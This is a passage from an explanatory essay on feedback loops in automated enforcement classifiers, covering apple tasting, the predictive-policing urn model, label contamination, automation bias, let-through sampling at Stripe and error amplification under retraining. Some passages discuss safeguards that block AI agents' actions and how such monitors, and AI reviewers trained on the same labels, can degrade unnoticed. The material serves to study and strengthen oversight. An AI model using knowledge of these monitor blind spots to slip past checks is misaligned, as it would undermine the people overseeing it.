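Here *L* is the Littlestone dimension, a measure of how complicated the set of possible classifiers is. It equals the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner would make in the worst case with full feedback. The result assumes that some classifier in the set is always right. If *L* is 10 and *T* is a million, the best learner makes at most 10 mistakes with full feedback, while the bound for apple tasting is around 12,000, ignoring constant factors.

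So learning is still possible with one-sided feedback, but such a guarantee requires the learner to taste some apples just for information, which a review threshold never does. Before Chase and Mehalel's result, nearly all known methods tasted at random. One of them, Helmbold and colleagues' STAP algorithm, tastes a random selection of the apples it would otherwise have left alone.

*Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) used STAP to train a classifier that predicts when an expert would disagree with a heuristic. The classifier receives the true label only when it predicts disagreement. Some of the heuristic's actions were much more common than others, so the researchers ran STAP separately for each action, and where the imbalance was large they had to query the expert more often than STAP prescribed. A platform with many policies would probably need to do something similar,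 since a single random sample would consist mostly of its most common kinds of content.

Several papers from 2026 study learners that can abstain from predicting. In the censored setting of *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026), the learner receives the label only if it made a prediction. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) gives an algorithm for this setting that matches the full-feedback guarantee up to constant factors, apart from a small number of additional abstentions. The algorithm changes its model only after making a mistake, so it would not use the labels it misses by abstaining.

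That guarantee holds against an "oblivious" adversary, one who chooses the misleading items without reacting to the learner, but spammers do react. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) is closer to enforcement in this respect, because in its model the population responds to each published classifier. The decision-maker then sees labels only for cases that score above a threshold. If the next classifier is trained on those cases alone, which the paper calls the naive solution, the current classifier influences both how people behave and which cases the next one learns from.

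*Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) lets the learner choose the order in which it classifies items from a fixed pool, much as a review team can with a backlog. The learner still receives no label for any item it predicts is negative.

### The urn model

Feedback can also distort how attention is divided among items that have some chance of review. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses software that sends police to neighbourhoods with recorded incidents, then adds what officers find there to the records. If we replace neighbourhoods with topics and officers with reviewers, the same model describes a review queue that prioritises topics where reviewers found violations before.

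The model is an urn with red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day someone draws a ball at random, and one officer goes to the matching area. The officer finds a crime with probability λ_A in area A and λ_B in area B. The drawn ball then goes back in the urn, along with another of the same colour if the officer found a crime. The share of red balls represents the system's current estimate of the share of crime that happens in A.

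If the two areas have equal crime rates, the red share settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution, which depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn started with. If the urn starts with one of each, every final split is equally likely, so 90–10 is as likely as 50–50. If it starts with 100 of each, the split will end up near 50–50, but because of the starting balls, not because the officers have discovered that the areas are alike.

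Suppose that a visit finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% in B. In proportion to crime, A should get 10/21 of the patrols, or 47.6%. If the urn starts with equal numbers of balls, 47.6% of the next balls added are red, which pulls the red share slightly below half. The officer then visits A a little less often. By the time the red share is 47.6%, only 45.2% of new balls are red. The red share of new balls is always lower than that of the urn, so the urn's red share keeps falling. B gains more balls both because it has more crime and because it gets more visits. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run all patrols go to B, with probability 1.

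With rates this close, the share of red balls falls toward zero very slowly. Ignoring chance and starting from one ball of each colour, the number of red balls grows as the number of black balls to the power 10/11, so after a million black balls the urn would still be about 22% red. A real system might be replaced long before it got near zero, although 22% is already less than half of what A should get. The share falls faster when the rates differ more. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn on data from Oakland, where estimated drug use would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the first of two areas. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn converged on sending all patrols there.

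Reports from residents reduce the distortion because they come in regardless of where the officer is. If reported and discovered incidents count equally, and both match the true crime rates, then under the paper's formula A receives 46.4% of patrols in the 10%-and-11% example, close to the correct 47.6%. This is a strong reason to keep a source of labels that doesn't depend on the classifier. But the calculation assumes accurate reports. Ensign and colleagues point to evidence that crime reports are noisy and skewed by area, and user reports on platforms have their own problems.

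Their correction is simple. When the officer finds a crime, someone draws a second ball, and the new ball goes in only if the second ball has the other colour. If *r* is the red share, the chances of adding a ball on a given day are

red: *r* · λ_A · (1 − *r*)

black: (1 − *r*) · λ_B · *r*.

The probabilities of adding a red ball and a black ball both contain the factor *r*(1 − *r*), so the balls are added in the ratio λ_A to λ_B, and the urn converges to the true ratio of crime rates. If police make 90% of their visits to A, the system drops 90% of the incidents they find there and 10% of those they find in B. It could instead keep every record and divide its weight by the probability of the visit, which survey statisticians call Horvitz–Thompson estimation.

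The correction changes only the input data, so Ensign and colleagues could apply it to PredPol, a commercial policing program, without altering the program. In 300 simulated one-year runs, PredPol's predictions fluctuated wildly without the correction, while the corrected ones were still noisy but stayed around the right ratio. The urn is much simpler than a moderation system, since it has two areas and records only that an incident happened. The larger obstacle for a threshold rule is that the correction needs every area to have some chance of a visit. Posts scoring below 0.6 have no chance of being reviewed, so there are no records to reweight.

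Censoring can also shrink an estimate steadily, without any randomness. *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* (2026) proves this for demand forecasting, where a seller who runs out of stock never learns how much more customers wanted. Suppose demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the seller sets the next stock level by averaging the true mean from old, complete records with the mean demand on recent days when stock did not run out. If the stock level starts at the true mean of 50, it falls to 37.5, then 34.4, and settles at about 33. A platform's review capacity could shrink in a similar way if the platform set it by how many violations its reviewers had found.

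### When blocking removes the outcome

A removed post usually still exists on the platform's servers, so a reviewer can supply a missing label by reading the post, even a month later, and deciding whether it broke the rules. If reviewers checked a random 600 of the 6,000 automatic removals, they should find about 30 permitted posts.

Stripe, a payments company, tells its customers that they cannot know which blocked charges would have been fraudulent. The fraud label comes from a chargeback, which happens when a cardholder disputes a completed payment, and a blocked payment never completes.

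Reviewers can label a blocked action if "violating" describes the action itself, but they may not be able to if it describes the consequences. Agents attempt both kinds of action. If an agent tries to send a confidential file to an outside address, a reviewer can recognise the breach from the log whether or not the file went out. If it tries to run an unfamiliar script, running the script may be the only way to learn whether it would damage anything. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026), a theoretical paper, considers a gate that executes only the actions its predictor scores highly. If the gate wrongly gives an action a low score, the action doesn't run, so nobody observes its outcome or corrects the score. Adding randomness among the actions above the cutoff doesn't help, because those below it still have zero chance of running.

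Treating a prevented harm as if there had been no danger biases the next model. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions and shows that a certain drug raises the risk. Doctors who see the score take patients off the drug, and fewer of those patients end up in hospital. If analysts then fit a new score to the patients' original prescriptions and their later admissions, the drug looks safer than it is, and stopping it looks unnecessary. Doctors who trusted the new score might start prescribing the drug again.

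Liley and colleagues describe repeated retraining as a recursion. If ρₑ is the score for one kind of case in round *e*, the next round's score is

ρₑ₊₁ = *h*(ρₑ),

where *h* gives the risk that remains after people have responded to the score. A higher score leads to more intervention and so to a lower remaining risk, which makes *h* a decreasing function. For example, let the untreated risk be 80%, and suppose that intervention reduces it in proportion to the score, so that *h*(ρ) = 0.8 × (1 − ρ). The scores run 0.80, 0.16, 0.67, 0.26, and eventually settle at about 0.44. At that point the score accurately predicts what happens when people respond to a score of 0.44, but it badly understates the danger of leaving the case alone. If the response is strong enough, the scores never settle and end up alternating between two values.

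Suppose an agent's action would cause harm 95% of the time, the classifier scores it 0.95, and a rule blocks everything above 0.9 and allows the rest. Because the action is blocked, the logs show no harm from it. If engineers therefore label it "not violating", the next classifier gives it a low score and the rule allows it. The harm returns, and the version after that blocks the action again. The alternation is this regular only if engineers train on just the latest round of data, as Liley and colleagues also assume; older data would dampen it. Leaving blocked actions out of training avoids the mislabeling, but then the classifier learns nothing about them.

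Preventive action can sometimes increase a risk instead of hiding it. In an example of an outcome loop from Pagan and colleagues, a lender charges a borrower more because a model predicts default, and the higher interest makes default more likely. Blocking makes the predicted harm less likely, so a blocking system is more likely to underestimate the dangers it handles well.

Liley and colleagues show that a better method of fitting the model can produce worse observed performance once interventions are in place, so a team might reject an improvement. They consider several remedies. Analysts can model the effect of the intervention explicitly, which requires knowing what people did in response to each score. They can also keep the score fixed and design the interventions directly, or keep using the old score and apply the new one to the risk that remains. This last idea comes from a part of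 the paper that was not peer reviewed. The most straightforward remedy is a hold-out set, a random group of cases for which nobody computes the score, so that it can't guide any intervention. The drawback is that people in this group lose whatever protection the score would have given them.

### Exploration samples and weights

An exploration sample applies the same idea to enforcement. The platform picks items at random, with known probabilities, and labels them whatever their scores. Most of the posts it needs to explore fall below the review threshold and are already up, so it can label them without letting through any additional posts.

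Suppose reviewers label a random sample of 5,000 of the 986,000 items that the rules allowed. Each sampled item represents about 197 allowed items (986,000 ÷ 5,000). The reviewers should find about 10 violations, so the platform would estimate that it missed about 1,970 (10 × 197). That is close to the true 2,000 and gives a recall of about 80%.

Multiplying by 197 is an example of inverse-probability weighting. An item that had probability *p* of entering the sample gets a weight of 1/*p*, which makes up for the similar items that were left out. Engineers can use the same weights to train and test the classifier.

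Ten violations is a small count, though, and chance alone could easily have produced 5 or 18. The estimated number of misses would then have been about 1,000 or 3,500, and recall about 89% or 70%. The sample also increases the number of posts reviewers must read by more than 60%, and ten new examples won't directly improve a large classifier much. Apart from measurement, they are probably most useful for finding similar violations. For example, a reviewer who finds two posts with the same unfamiliar slang can search for the rest.

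A platform can find more violations by sampling where it expects them. Suppose the 20,000 allowed items with the highest scores contain 1,000 of the 2,000 misses. A random sample of 5,000 from this band would yield about 250 violations, each representing four in the band. This is far better for training, but it provides no information about the other 966,000 items, which contain the remaining 1,000 misses. If the slang posts score 0.3 and the band starts at 0.5, they still go unlabeled.

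Splitting the effort covers both but makes the estimate of misses imprecise. With 4,000 items from the band and 1,000 from everywhere else, reviewers should find about 200 violations in the band and about one outside it. Each violation found outside the band has a weight of 966, so finding none or two instead of one would change the estimated number of misses by nearly a thousand.

### Letting blocked payments through

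In payments, the missing outcomes are for charges that score above the threshold and are blocked, since Stripe eventually learns whether a charge it allowed was fraudulent. Manapat described the company's solution in a 2018 conference talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*. Stripe's fraud product, Radar, has the familiar two layers.

Manapat describes a team that trains a fraud model, blocks every payment that scores above 50, and trains the same kind of model again a year later. The new model performs much worse because the first one had been blocking the payments that looked most like fraud, so the new model's training data had no outcomes for them. Manapat agrees that fraudsters also adapt, but says this does not explain such a large drop.

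The solution is to let through a random 5% of the payments that would otherwise be blocked and give each a weight of 20. In a made-up example, 100,000 out of a million payments score above 50 and would be blocked. Stripe lets 5,000 of them through, and 4,000 are fraudulent, which implies about 80,000 frauds among the 100,000. Another 10,000 frauds scored below 50 and went through. The model therefore catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, a recall of 89%, and its precision is 80%. Stripe could not calculate either figure without the 5% sample.

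Letting through a flat 5% of the payments the rule would block wastes money on those that are almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat recommends letting more through just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at a score of 100. He compares this to a budget: a risk team might accept $10,000 a month in deliberate fraud losses. The system logs the score, the probability of letting the payment through, the original decision and the final one, so an auditor can still reconstruct what the fixed rule would have done despite the randomness. A team can also use the same data to test any number of new models and thresholds, whereas an A/B test compares only the versions that are running.

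Stripe found that very low probabilities made its rolling 90-day precision and recall figures unstable, because a single payment that had a one-in-10,000 chance of going through carries a weight of 10,000 as long as it is in the window. Manapat also warns that the method requires independent events. Someone with a stolen card may try it ten times in a row, so he suggests making one random decision for the whole checkout session.

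It is unclear whether Stripe still does this. A later Stripe engineering post, *How we built it*, does not mention a let-through sample. It puts fraud at roughly one in 1,000 payments and reports that Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate ones. If those figures are right, a million payments would include about 1,000 frauds and about 1,000 wrongly blocked legitimate payments. Even if Radar caught every fraud, around half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate. These rough figures suggest that outcomes for blocked payments are well worth having, and a company needs some way of estimating those outcomes to know how often it wrongly blocks payments.

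### When nobody can let the action through

This method suits fraud because the losses are financial, and a company can cap and repay them. A platform can't publish a random 5% of the child abuse images it would have blocked, and a company shouldn't let an agent run a random 5% of the commands that appear to wipe a production database. The mathematics requires every action to have some chance of running, which conflicts with a safety policy that must always block certain actions.

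If the label describes the item itself, people can review a random sample of blocked items without releasing any of them. If the label depends on consequences, a team might run the action in an isolated copy of the system. This should work for a command whose effects stay inside the copy, but much less well for an email whose harm depends on what the recipient does. A team can also let through only those actions that score just above the threshold and whose damage would be small and reversible, but the scores of the most dangerous actions then remain untested against real outcomes.

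The remaining option is expert judgement. After a cardiac arrest, treatment decisions can prevent anyone from observing whether a patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses ordinary accuracy measures for patients whose outcome is certain, and compares the model with experts' guesses about what would have happened for the rest. Security staff could make similar guesses about blocked agent actions. A good score on those cases would mean that the classifier agrees with the staff, but if both make the same mistakes, no outcome will ever correct them.

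## Do the labels record the truth or the classifier's own opinion?

Label contamination occurs when a classifier's output influences the labels it later trains on. Contaminated labels are harder to spot than missing ones because they look like any other label, so engineers may train on them as though they were independent evidence. The influence can occur with no person involved, or it can come through reviewers who see the classifier's predictions or AI reviewers that learned from the same data.

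### Removals counted as violations

If engineers in the running example export all 6,000 automatic removals as confirmed violations, 300 of the labels are wrong. All 300 are on permitted posts that the classifier scored at 0.9 or more, so the errors are concentrated where the classifier was already overconfident.

The next retraining teaches the classifier to give a score of 1 to a permitted post it had scored 0.91, which also tends to raise its scores for similar permitted posts. Some that used to score 0.88 and go to a reviewer now score above 0.9, so the rule removes them automatically, and the next export adds them to the training set as violations.

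Engineers can make the opposite mistake with allowed posts. If they label all 986,000 as "not violating", 2,000 of those labels are wrong. Those 2,000 posts are only 0.2% of the allowed posts but a fifth of all violations on the platform. Even if reviewers judged every post in the middle band correctly, the dataset would have 8,300 posts labeled as violating, when the true number is 10,000.

The rule contributes to this even when the scores are accurate. Suppose that 95% of the posts scoring 0.95 violate the policy. The rule removes all of them and the export labels them all as violating, so the training labels omit the 5% uncertainty in their scores.

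A test that uses the same labels will favour the old classifier. A better classifier might score the 300 permitted posts at 0.2. Measured against the exported labels, it would miss 300 violations, while the old classifier would get all 6,000 right by definition.

### Reviewers who see the score

Human review corrects the classifier only to the extent that reviewers judge for themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. The size of this bias appears to vary by task, interface and accountability, so a figure from one workplace is a poor guide to another.

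Suppose the review screen marks 3,000 of the 8,000 queued posts as "likely violating", and half of those do violate the policy. Among the 5,000 unmarked posts, 800 violate it. If reviewers judge four posts in five correctly and go along with the screen on the fifth, they will label 300 permitted posts as violating and 160 violating posts as permitted. These 460 errors make up under 6% of the labels, but each one repeats an error of the classifier, and retraining on them would reinforce those errors.

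*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment on this kind of checking. The researchers recruited 2,784 people online to check suggested values for carbon dioxide emissions against tables in company reports. Each participant saw ten suggestions. The researchers varied whether the first three were right, whether participants who flagged an error also had to correct it, and whether good work earned a bonus.

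Participants who had to supply corrections accepted more wrong suggestions. The bonus had no consistent effect. The strongest predictor of performance was a person's attitude towards AI, measured a week earlier in a seemingly unrelated survey. Sceptics caught errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, while people who favoured automation relied on it too much.

Checking a number in a table is very different from moderating content. A suggestion can probably sway people more when they are judging borderline hate speech, but professional moderators may be harder to sway than people recruited online. The finding about effort seems the most likely to carry over to moderation. If reviewers can confirm a removal with one click but have to choose a policy and write a reason to reverse it, some will confirm removals that they would have reversed if both choices took the same effort.

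Contaminated labels can also pass a common quality check, which is whether annotators agree with each other. Beck and colleagues point out that agreement may overstate label quality when every annotator saw the same suggestion. For example, Roblox's 80% agreement test would be much weaker evidence of consistency if the annotators had all seen the classifier's score first.

### When hints improve the labels

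Showing reviewers the classifier's output can also improve their labels. Deodhar, Ma and colleagues tested this at Google with people who regularly moderate video (*A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews*, 2022). These reviewers have limited time for each video and hundreds of detailed policies to remember, so they can easily skip the few seconds that matter.

The researchers tried two designs. In one, reviewers saw the classifier's scores as a line graph along the video's timeline. In the other, they saw specific segments marked as probable violations of a named policy and could accept or reject each one. Two reviewers from a pool of 400 generalists judged each test video, and the researchers compared their decisions with those of one reviewer from a separate pool of 150 experts.

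On a sample of live traffic, the graph raised the generalists' precision by about 10% and their recall by about 1%, relative to reviews without hints. Adding marked segments raised precision by a further 10% and recall by 6%. Over three months, reviewers also supplied 12% to 13% more positive labels in three policy areas, and a measure of the classifiers' precision and recall across all thresholds rose by 5% to 9%. The reject button produced clean negative labels. Without it, an unmarked segment might only have meant that nobody had watched it.

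Deodhar and colleagues saw little evidence of automation bias. Reviewers accepted 35% of the marked segments, close to the 40% minimum precision the team had set when generating them. Of the violating segments that reviewers submitted, 56% did not overlap any marked segment.

The 35% acceptance rate is weak evidence that reviewers checked the hints, since accepting 35% of them at random would produce the same rate. The rise in precision is stronger evidence, because reviewers who accepted hints without checking would probably have made more wrong decisions. However, the paper describes the experts as "looking beyond ML-hints", which suggests that they may have seen the hints too. If so, any error that a hint caused both reviewers and experts to make would have counted as a correct decision.

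These reviewers also got constant practice in rejecting hints, because most of the hints were wrong. Reviewers get much less practice with a classifier that is right 95% of the time. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on a system, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses.

The two studies may differ because a hint adds more when there is more material to review. In a half-hour video, it can direct the reviewer to a minute she might have skipped. A score beside a one-sentence post adds only the classifier's verdict, because she would have read the whole post anyway. The log of an AI agent that has made hundreds of tool calls is more like the video, so hints may well help there, although neither study tested agents.

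### AI reviewers and Meta's plan

A platform can also have a second AI system check the classifier's decisions. Suppose this reviewer checks the 6,000 automatic removals, and that it wrongly judges 10% of all permitted posts to be violating. If its mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, it would confirm about 30 of the 300 wrongful removals and catch the other 270. But if engineers trained it on the same labels, it will probably misjudge the same posts. If it misjudged 80% of the 300, it would confirm 240 of them.

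The AI reviewer could have the same overall accuracy in both cases, since 300 posts are a tiny fraction of the 990,000 permitted ones. To find out how independent the reviewer is of the classifier, the platform has to test it specifically on posts that the classifier got wrong, and people must find those posts first. Companies face the same problem when they use one language model to check the agent actions that another has blocked.

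On its March 2026 page, Meta describes a phased move to "AI-first enforcement". It will make the move only where the new AI systems have consistently outperformed the existing ones in all its tests, which compare the systems' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. People will still make the most complex and high-impact decisions, including final rulings on appeals against disabled accounts.

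Meta also reports early results from three systems. One stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no existing review team had caught. Another found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The third cut user reports of high-profile impersonation by 80%. The first two results depend on which items really violated the policy, and Meta does not explain how it determined that. The third is measured by user reports, which at least come from outside the AI system.

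The page does not mention the outside companies that employ many content moderators, or whether the AI systems' decisions will become training labels, so any effect on labels is an inference. If people review fewer ordinary cases, Meta will collect fewer human labels, and a larger share of them will come from unusual cases. If Meta also trained new systems on the decisions of current ones, the share of labels made independently by people would fall further. The comparisons with experienced reviewers could supply good independent labels if the reviewers decide without seeing the AI's verdict, but Meta does not say whether they do.

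### Does retraining magnify the error?

The 300 wrong labels would matter less if each retraining simply carried them forward. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, study how such errors could grow. In their model, *y* is an item's true label (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and *ŷ* is the label that enters the training data:

- if *y* = 1, then *ŷ* = 1;
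- if *y* = 0 and the classifier flags the item, then *ŷ* = 1 with probability *p*;
- otherwise *ŷ* = 0.

The parameter *p* is the chance that a false positive becomes the recorded label. If a platform counts every removal as a violation and never corrects one, *p* is 1 for automatic removals. If blind checks or successful appeals corrected 75 of the 300 wrong labels, *p* would be 0.75. For simplicity, only false positives can corrupt labels in this model, but the same reasoning would apply if only false negatives did.

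The researchers simulated this process on MIMIC-IV, a set of records from intensive care patients in Boston, using a model that predicted whether a patient would die within 48 hours. A false positive could conceivably lead to the predicted death if doctors responded by moving the patient from treatment to palliative care. The simulation trained the model on about three years of data, then updated it annually on labels that its own errors had corrupted, and tested each version on the following year's patients. Most experiments used the worst case, *p* = 1.

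The choice of threshold made a large difference. The threshold with the best F1 score had a false-positive rate of 0.19, meaning that the model wrongly flagged 19% of the patients who would survive the next 48 hours. The researchers compared this with a stricter threshold that had a false-positive rate of 0.09 and performed acceptably at the start. The model with the stricter threshold had a lower F1 score at first but ranked patients better on average after 2002. The researchers recommend choosing a threshold by its average performance over several simulated updates, not just its performance on the day of release.

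In their stricter version, the researchers also refitted the threshold at every update to keep the false-positive rate near 0.09. A platform that leaves its threshold at 0.9 lacks this protection, so its false-positive rate can rise with each retraining if contaminated labels push scores upward.

Those hospital rates are far higher than the false-positive rate for automatic removals in the running example, which is about 0.03% (300 of 990,000 permitted posts). But even a low rate can matter when violations are rare. At a rate of 1%, the platform would remove 9,900 permitted posts, nearly as many as there are real violations. Counting those removals as violations would corrupt only about 1% of all labels but a very large share of the positive ones.

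Correcting labels afterward worked better than an equivalent change in the threshold. Adam and colleagues compared a model with a false-positive rate of 0.2 and a random half of its errors corrected (*p* = 0.5) to one with a rate of 0.1 and no corrections (*p* = 1). Both initially added about the same number of wrong labels, but the first model deteriorated considerably less. A stricter threshold prevents only the errors near the old cutoff, so the most confident mistakes still enter the training data, while random corrections catch some of them. This is a good argument for checking removals at random, including those with very high scores.

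The model's capacity, meaning how complicated a pattern it can fit, also mattered. At a false-positive rate of 0.1, networks of different sizes showed no clear difference. At 0.2, the deepest network deteriorated much faster than logistic regression, even though it had performed better on clean labels once there was enough data. A flexible model can learn the particular mistakes in its labels, which a simple model tends to smooth over. Standard techniques that limit overfitting helped the deep network substantially. Moderation classifiers are usually much larger than these networks, but they are often pretrained on general text or images, and the study did not test pretrained models.

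Keeping old data also helped. Frequent updates caused no more damage than occasional ones when each update used all the data so far, but they caused more when each update used only a sliding window of recent data, because the clean labels from before deployment eventually dropped out of the window. A platform has the same reason to keep labels that people made before it automated enforcement, although some of those labels will become outdated as language and policies change.

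### Why the damage does not show

Suppose contaminated labels push another 1,000 permitted posts above the 0.9 threshold for automatic removal. The true precision of automatic removal falls from 95% (5,700 of 6,000 posts) to 81% (5,700 of 7,000). If the platform counts every removal as a violation, it will measure precision as 100% both before and after.

This is why performance can look stable, or even appear to improve, while the model gets worse. Adam and colleagues note that the usual trial before release doesn't catch the problem either. In this silent trial, a hospital runs the model without showing its predictions to clinicians, so the predictions can't contaminate the labels until the trial is over.

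*A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) analyses a general process that mixes a model's predictions back into its data. It gives conditions under which the gaps between predictions and recorded answers spread out indefinitely, and others under which they shrink to zero. Because some of the recorded answers are themselves predictions, the gaps can shrink without the predictions or the answers getting closer to the truth, even though this would look like success on a dashboard.

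Statistical cleaning does not reliably find wrong labels. Adam and colleagues tested methods for finding training examples that reduce a model's performance. On personal income data, the methods found randomly flipped labels better than chance, but labels that the model had corrupted were harder to find. On credit risk data, no method found the corrupted labels better than chance. Random errors are easier to find because they contradict similar examples, whereas a model's own errors tend to come in consistent groups.

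On the hospital data, the most effective remedy was to drop every new example that the model had flagged as positive. In the running example, this would mean excluding automatic removals from the training data. That would eliminate the 300 wrong labels but also 5,700 correct ones, leaving only the 2,300 violations from the review queue. The next classifier would then train on few of the most blatant violations, much like the problem Stripe had with blocked payments. Checking a weighted random sample of the removals would avoid this.

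A remedy that takes less effort is to adjust the training. If α is the known false-positive rate and *f* is the predicted probability, training uses α + (1 − α)*f* in place of *f*. With α at 0.2, a prediction of 0.5 counts as 0.6, so training on a positive label raises the model's prediction by less. This helped more on the hospital data than on the income data. It requires a good estimate of α, which cannot come from contaminated records.

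### How far can a bias grow?

Adam and colleagues show that errors can grow, but their simulations do not give a general limit on that growth. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, prove a limit for a simplified version of the problem. In each round, the dataset gains *m* new examples with independent human labels and *k* examples labelled by the current model. Engineers then retrain the model on everything collected so far.

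The theorem concerns a chosen bias statistic, such as the share of posts about some topic that the classifier labels as violating. Suppose people would label 20% of those posts that way, and a classifier trained on their labels does so for 20.5%. Training has added half a percentage point. Let δ be the most that training can add in this way, or take away. The theorem says that, however many rounds follow,

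amplification ≤ ((*m* + *k*)/*m*) × δ.

A rough calculation shows where this comes from. Suppose the classifier's excess eventually settles at *b*, and its training data have the same mix of labels as each new batch. The model-made share of the labels, *k*/(*m* + *k*), carries the excess *b*, and the human labels carry none. Training then adds δ, so

*b* = (*k*/(*m* + *k*)) × *b* + δ,

which gives *b* = ((*m* + *k*)/*m*) × δ.

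If δ is 0.5 points and each round uses 1,000 human labels and 9,000 model-made ones, the factor is 10 and the limit is 5 points. The classifier could then end up labelling 25% of the posts as violating, where people would label 20%. With 100 human labels and 9,900 model-made ones, the factor is 100 and the limit is 50 points, so the classifier could end up labelling as many as 70% of the posts as violating. With no human labels, the formula gives no limit.

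These are upper limits, and the real bias may be much smaller. They also don't directly measure accuracy. A classifier that wrongly removed 100 posts and wrongly allowed 100 others would still get the share of violating posts exactly right.

For enforcement, the theorem's assumptions matter more than its arithmetic. The most important is that every new item, whether a person or the model labels it, comes at random from the same fixed population rather than being selected by score. The theorem also assumes that δ holds for any set of labels on those items and does not increase as the dataset grows. To simplify the proof, Taori and Hashimoto treat the data as a fresh draw in every round.

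Enforcement data violate the assumption about selection. In the running example, reviewers label 8,000 posts and the rule labels another 6,000 by removing them. The formula gives a factor of only 1.75 for those numbers, but all the reviewers' labels are on posts that scored between 0.6 and 0.9. Among the automatic removals, *m* is zero except for a few appeals, so human labels cannot be relied on to correct a bias there. If reviewers saw the score before deciding, their labels don't fully count towards *m* either.

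Taori and Hashimoto also explain why a threshold rule is likely to increase δ. Suppose two-thirds of the women in a set of healthcare photos are nurses and one-third are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A classifier that always gives the most likely answer labels them all as nurses, and the next dataset contains no doctors. A classifier that answered "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time would make more mistakes on individual photos but preserve the proportions. A rule that removes everything above 0.9 works like the first classifier, because it turns "95% likely to violate" into "violating" every time.

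Their experiments show how much depends on δ. In one, they retrained an image classifier for 90 rounds on a dataset in which half the pictures were of dogs. The share of pictures it called dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when the classifier supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Accuracy improved in both cases because the dataset had grown tenfold.

Another experiment used photos of activities in which women appeared about 70% of the time. The first model predicted "female" 90% of the time, so δ was about 20 points. The formula's limits soon rose above 100%, which made them useless. After 16 rounds, the model predicted "female" for 97% of the photos when it supplied 80% of new labels, and for 95% when it supplied half. The extra human labels made little difference because a single round of training already added so much bias.

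The limit failed in one test on text generation. When a language model searched for the most probable continuation of a prompt, the average number of quotation marks in its output rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the formula allowed. Taori and Hashimoto had estimated δ from the first model alone, which can underestimate it, and the theorem's conditions may not have held for this method. A platform that estimated δ from a single release could also underestimate it.

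### When a model's own labels help

Training on a model's own predictions can also improve it. Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* for two classes that a straight boundary can separate. Each training label is wrong with the same probability, below one half, independently of the others. A model trained on enough of these labels averages out much of the noise, so its predictions can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. Retraining on those predictions instead of the original labels then gives a better model.

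The gain depends on how far apart the classes are. In an illustration, retraining raised test accuracy from 89% to about 98% when the classes were well separated, but brought no improvement when they were close together. The proof also requires a high level of label noise and a dataset size within a certain range.

Das and colleagues had more success in practice with a selective version, which retrains only on examples where the prediction matches the given label. On labels to which they had added noise to protect privacy, it improved accuracy by 6.4% for a set of images in 100 categories and by 11.7% for a set of news articles. *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining* (Javanmard, Das and colleagues, 2025) works out the best way to combine given labels with predictions over several rounds. The best method gives less weight to a given label when flips are more common, and more weight to a confident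 prediction when the current model is more accurate. This paper, too, assumes that labels flip independently and at random.

These results don't contradict Adam and colleagues, because the errors come from different sources. If tired reviewers mislabel posts at random, a classifier that has learned from many other posts can often spot the mistakes, but it has no independent information to correct mistakes it made itself. The selective method would not help either, because a label copied from the classifier's decision always matches that decision and so passes the check even when it is wrong.

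A platform could therefore reasonably use its classifier to question some labels but not others. Reviewers' random slips on clear cases, such as obvious spam, come close to what these theorems assume, but errors in automatic removals do not. User reports probably fall in between, since some people report carelessly while others coordinate.

### CHARTwatch

Evidence from a deployed system suggests that contamination can be modest over one update and still matter over many. Since October 2020, CHARTwatch has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about patients likely to deteriorate. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues surveyed clinicians and reviewed patient charts for 100 consecutive alerts, then used the findings to simulate retraining under a range of assumptions.

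Here the wrong labels come from correct alerts, because staff prevented the deterioration that the model predicted. Liley and colleagues describe this problem using hospital admissions. Adam and colleagues explicitly exclude it from their definition of error amplification.

The contamination rate depends on how many cases the model catches and how often an alert changes the outcome. Suppose 100 patients would deteriorate without help, the model flags 70 of them, and staff save 10% of those. Then 7 of the 100 enter the data with the wrong label. If staff saved half of those flagged, 35 would. Colacci and colleagues found that the 10% scenario was closest to what they observed.

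In one set of simulations, contamination changed AUC by less than 2% at any one retraining, but the effect added up over time. A drop of 0.01 might pass for normal variation in a single update, but five such drops would lower a model's AUC from 0.80 to 0.75. Excluding patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate may reduce the problem, but it also discards genuine false alarms that the model should learn from.

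The result probably applies better to blocked agent actions than to removed posts, because reviewers can still read removed posts. But the size of the loss comes from one hospital's model, so it is weak evidence of how fast an agent's safeguard would deteriorate.

### Blind relabelling and separate reviewer pools

The direct way to measure how much the classifier has influenced the labels is to have people label a random sample of items without seeing the score, any highlighted passage or the action taken. Reviewers also shouldn't be able to guess the classifier's verdict from the queue. If they know that they are seeing only removed posts, and that 95% of removals are usually correct, they have a strong hint. Mixing removed posts with allowed ones avoids this.

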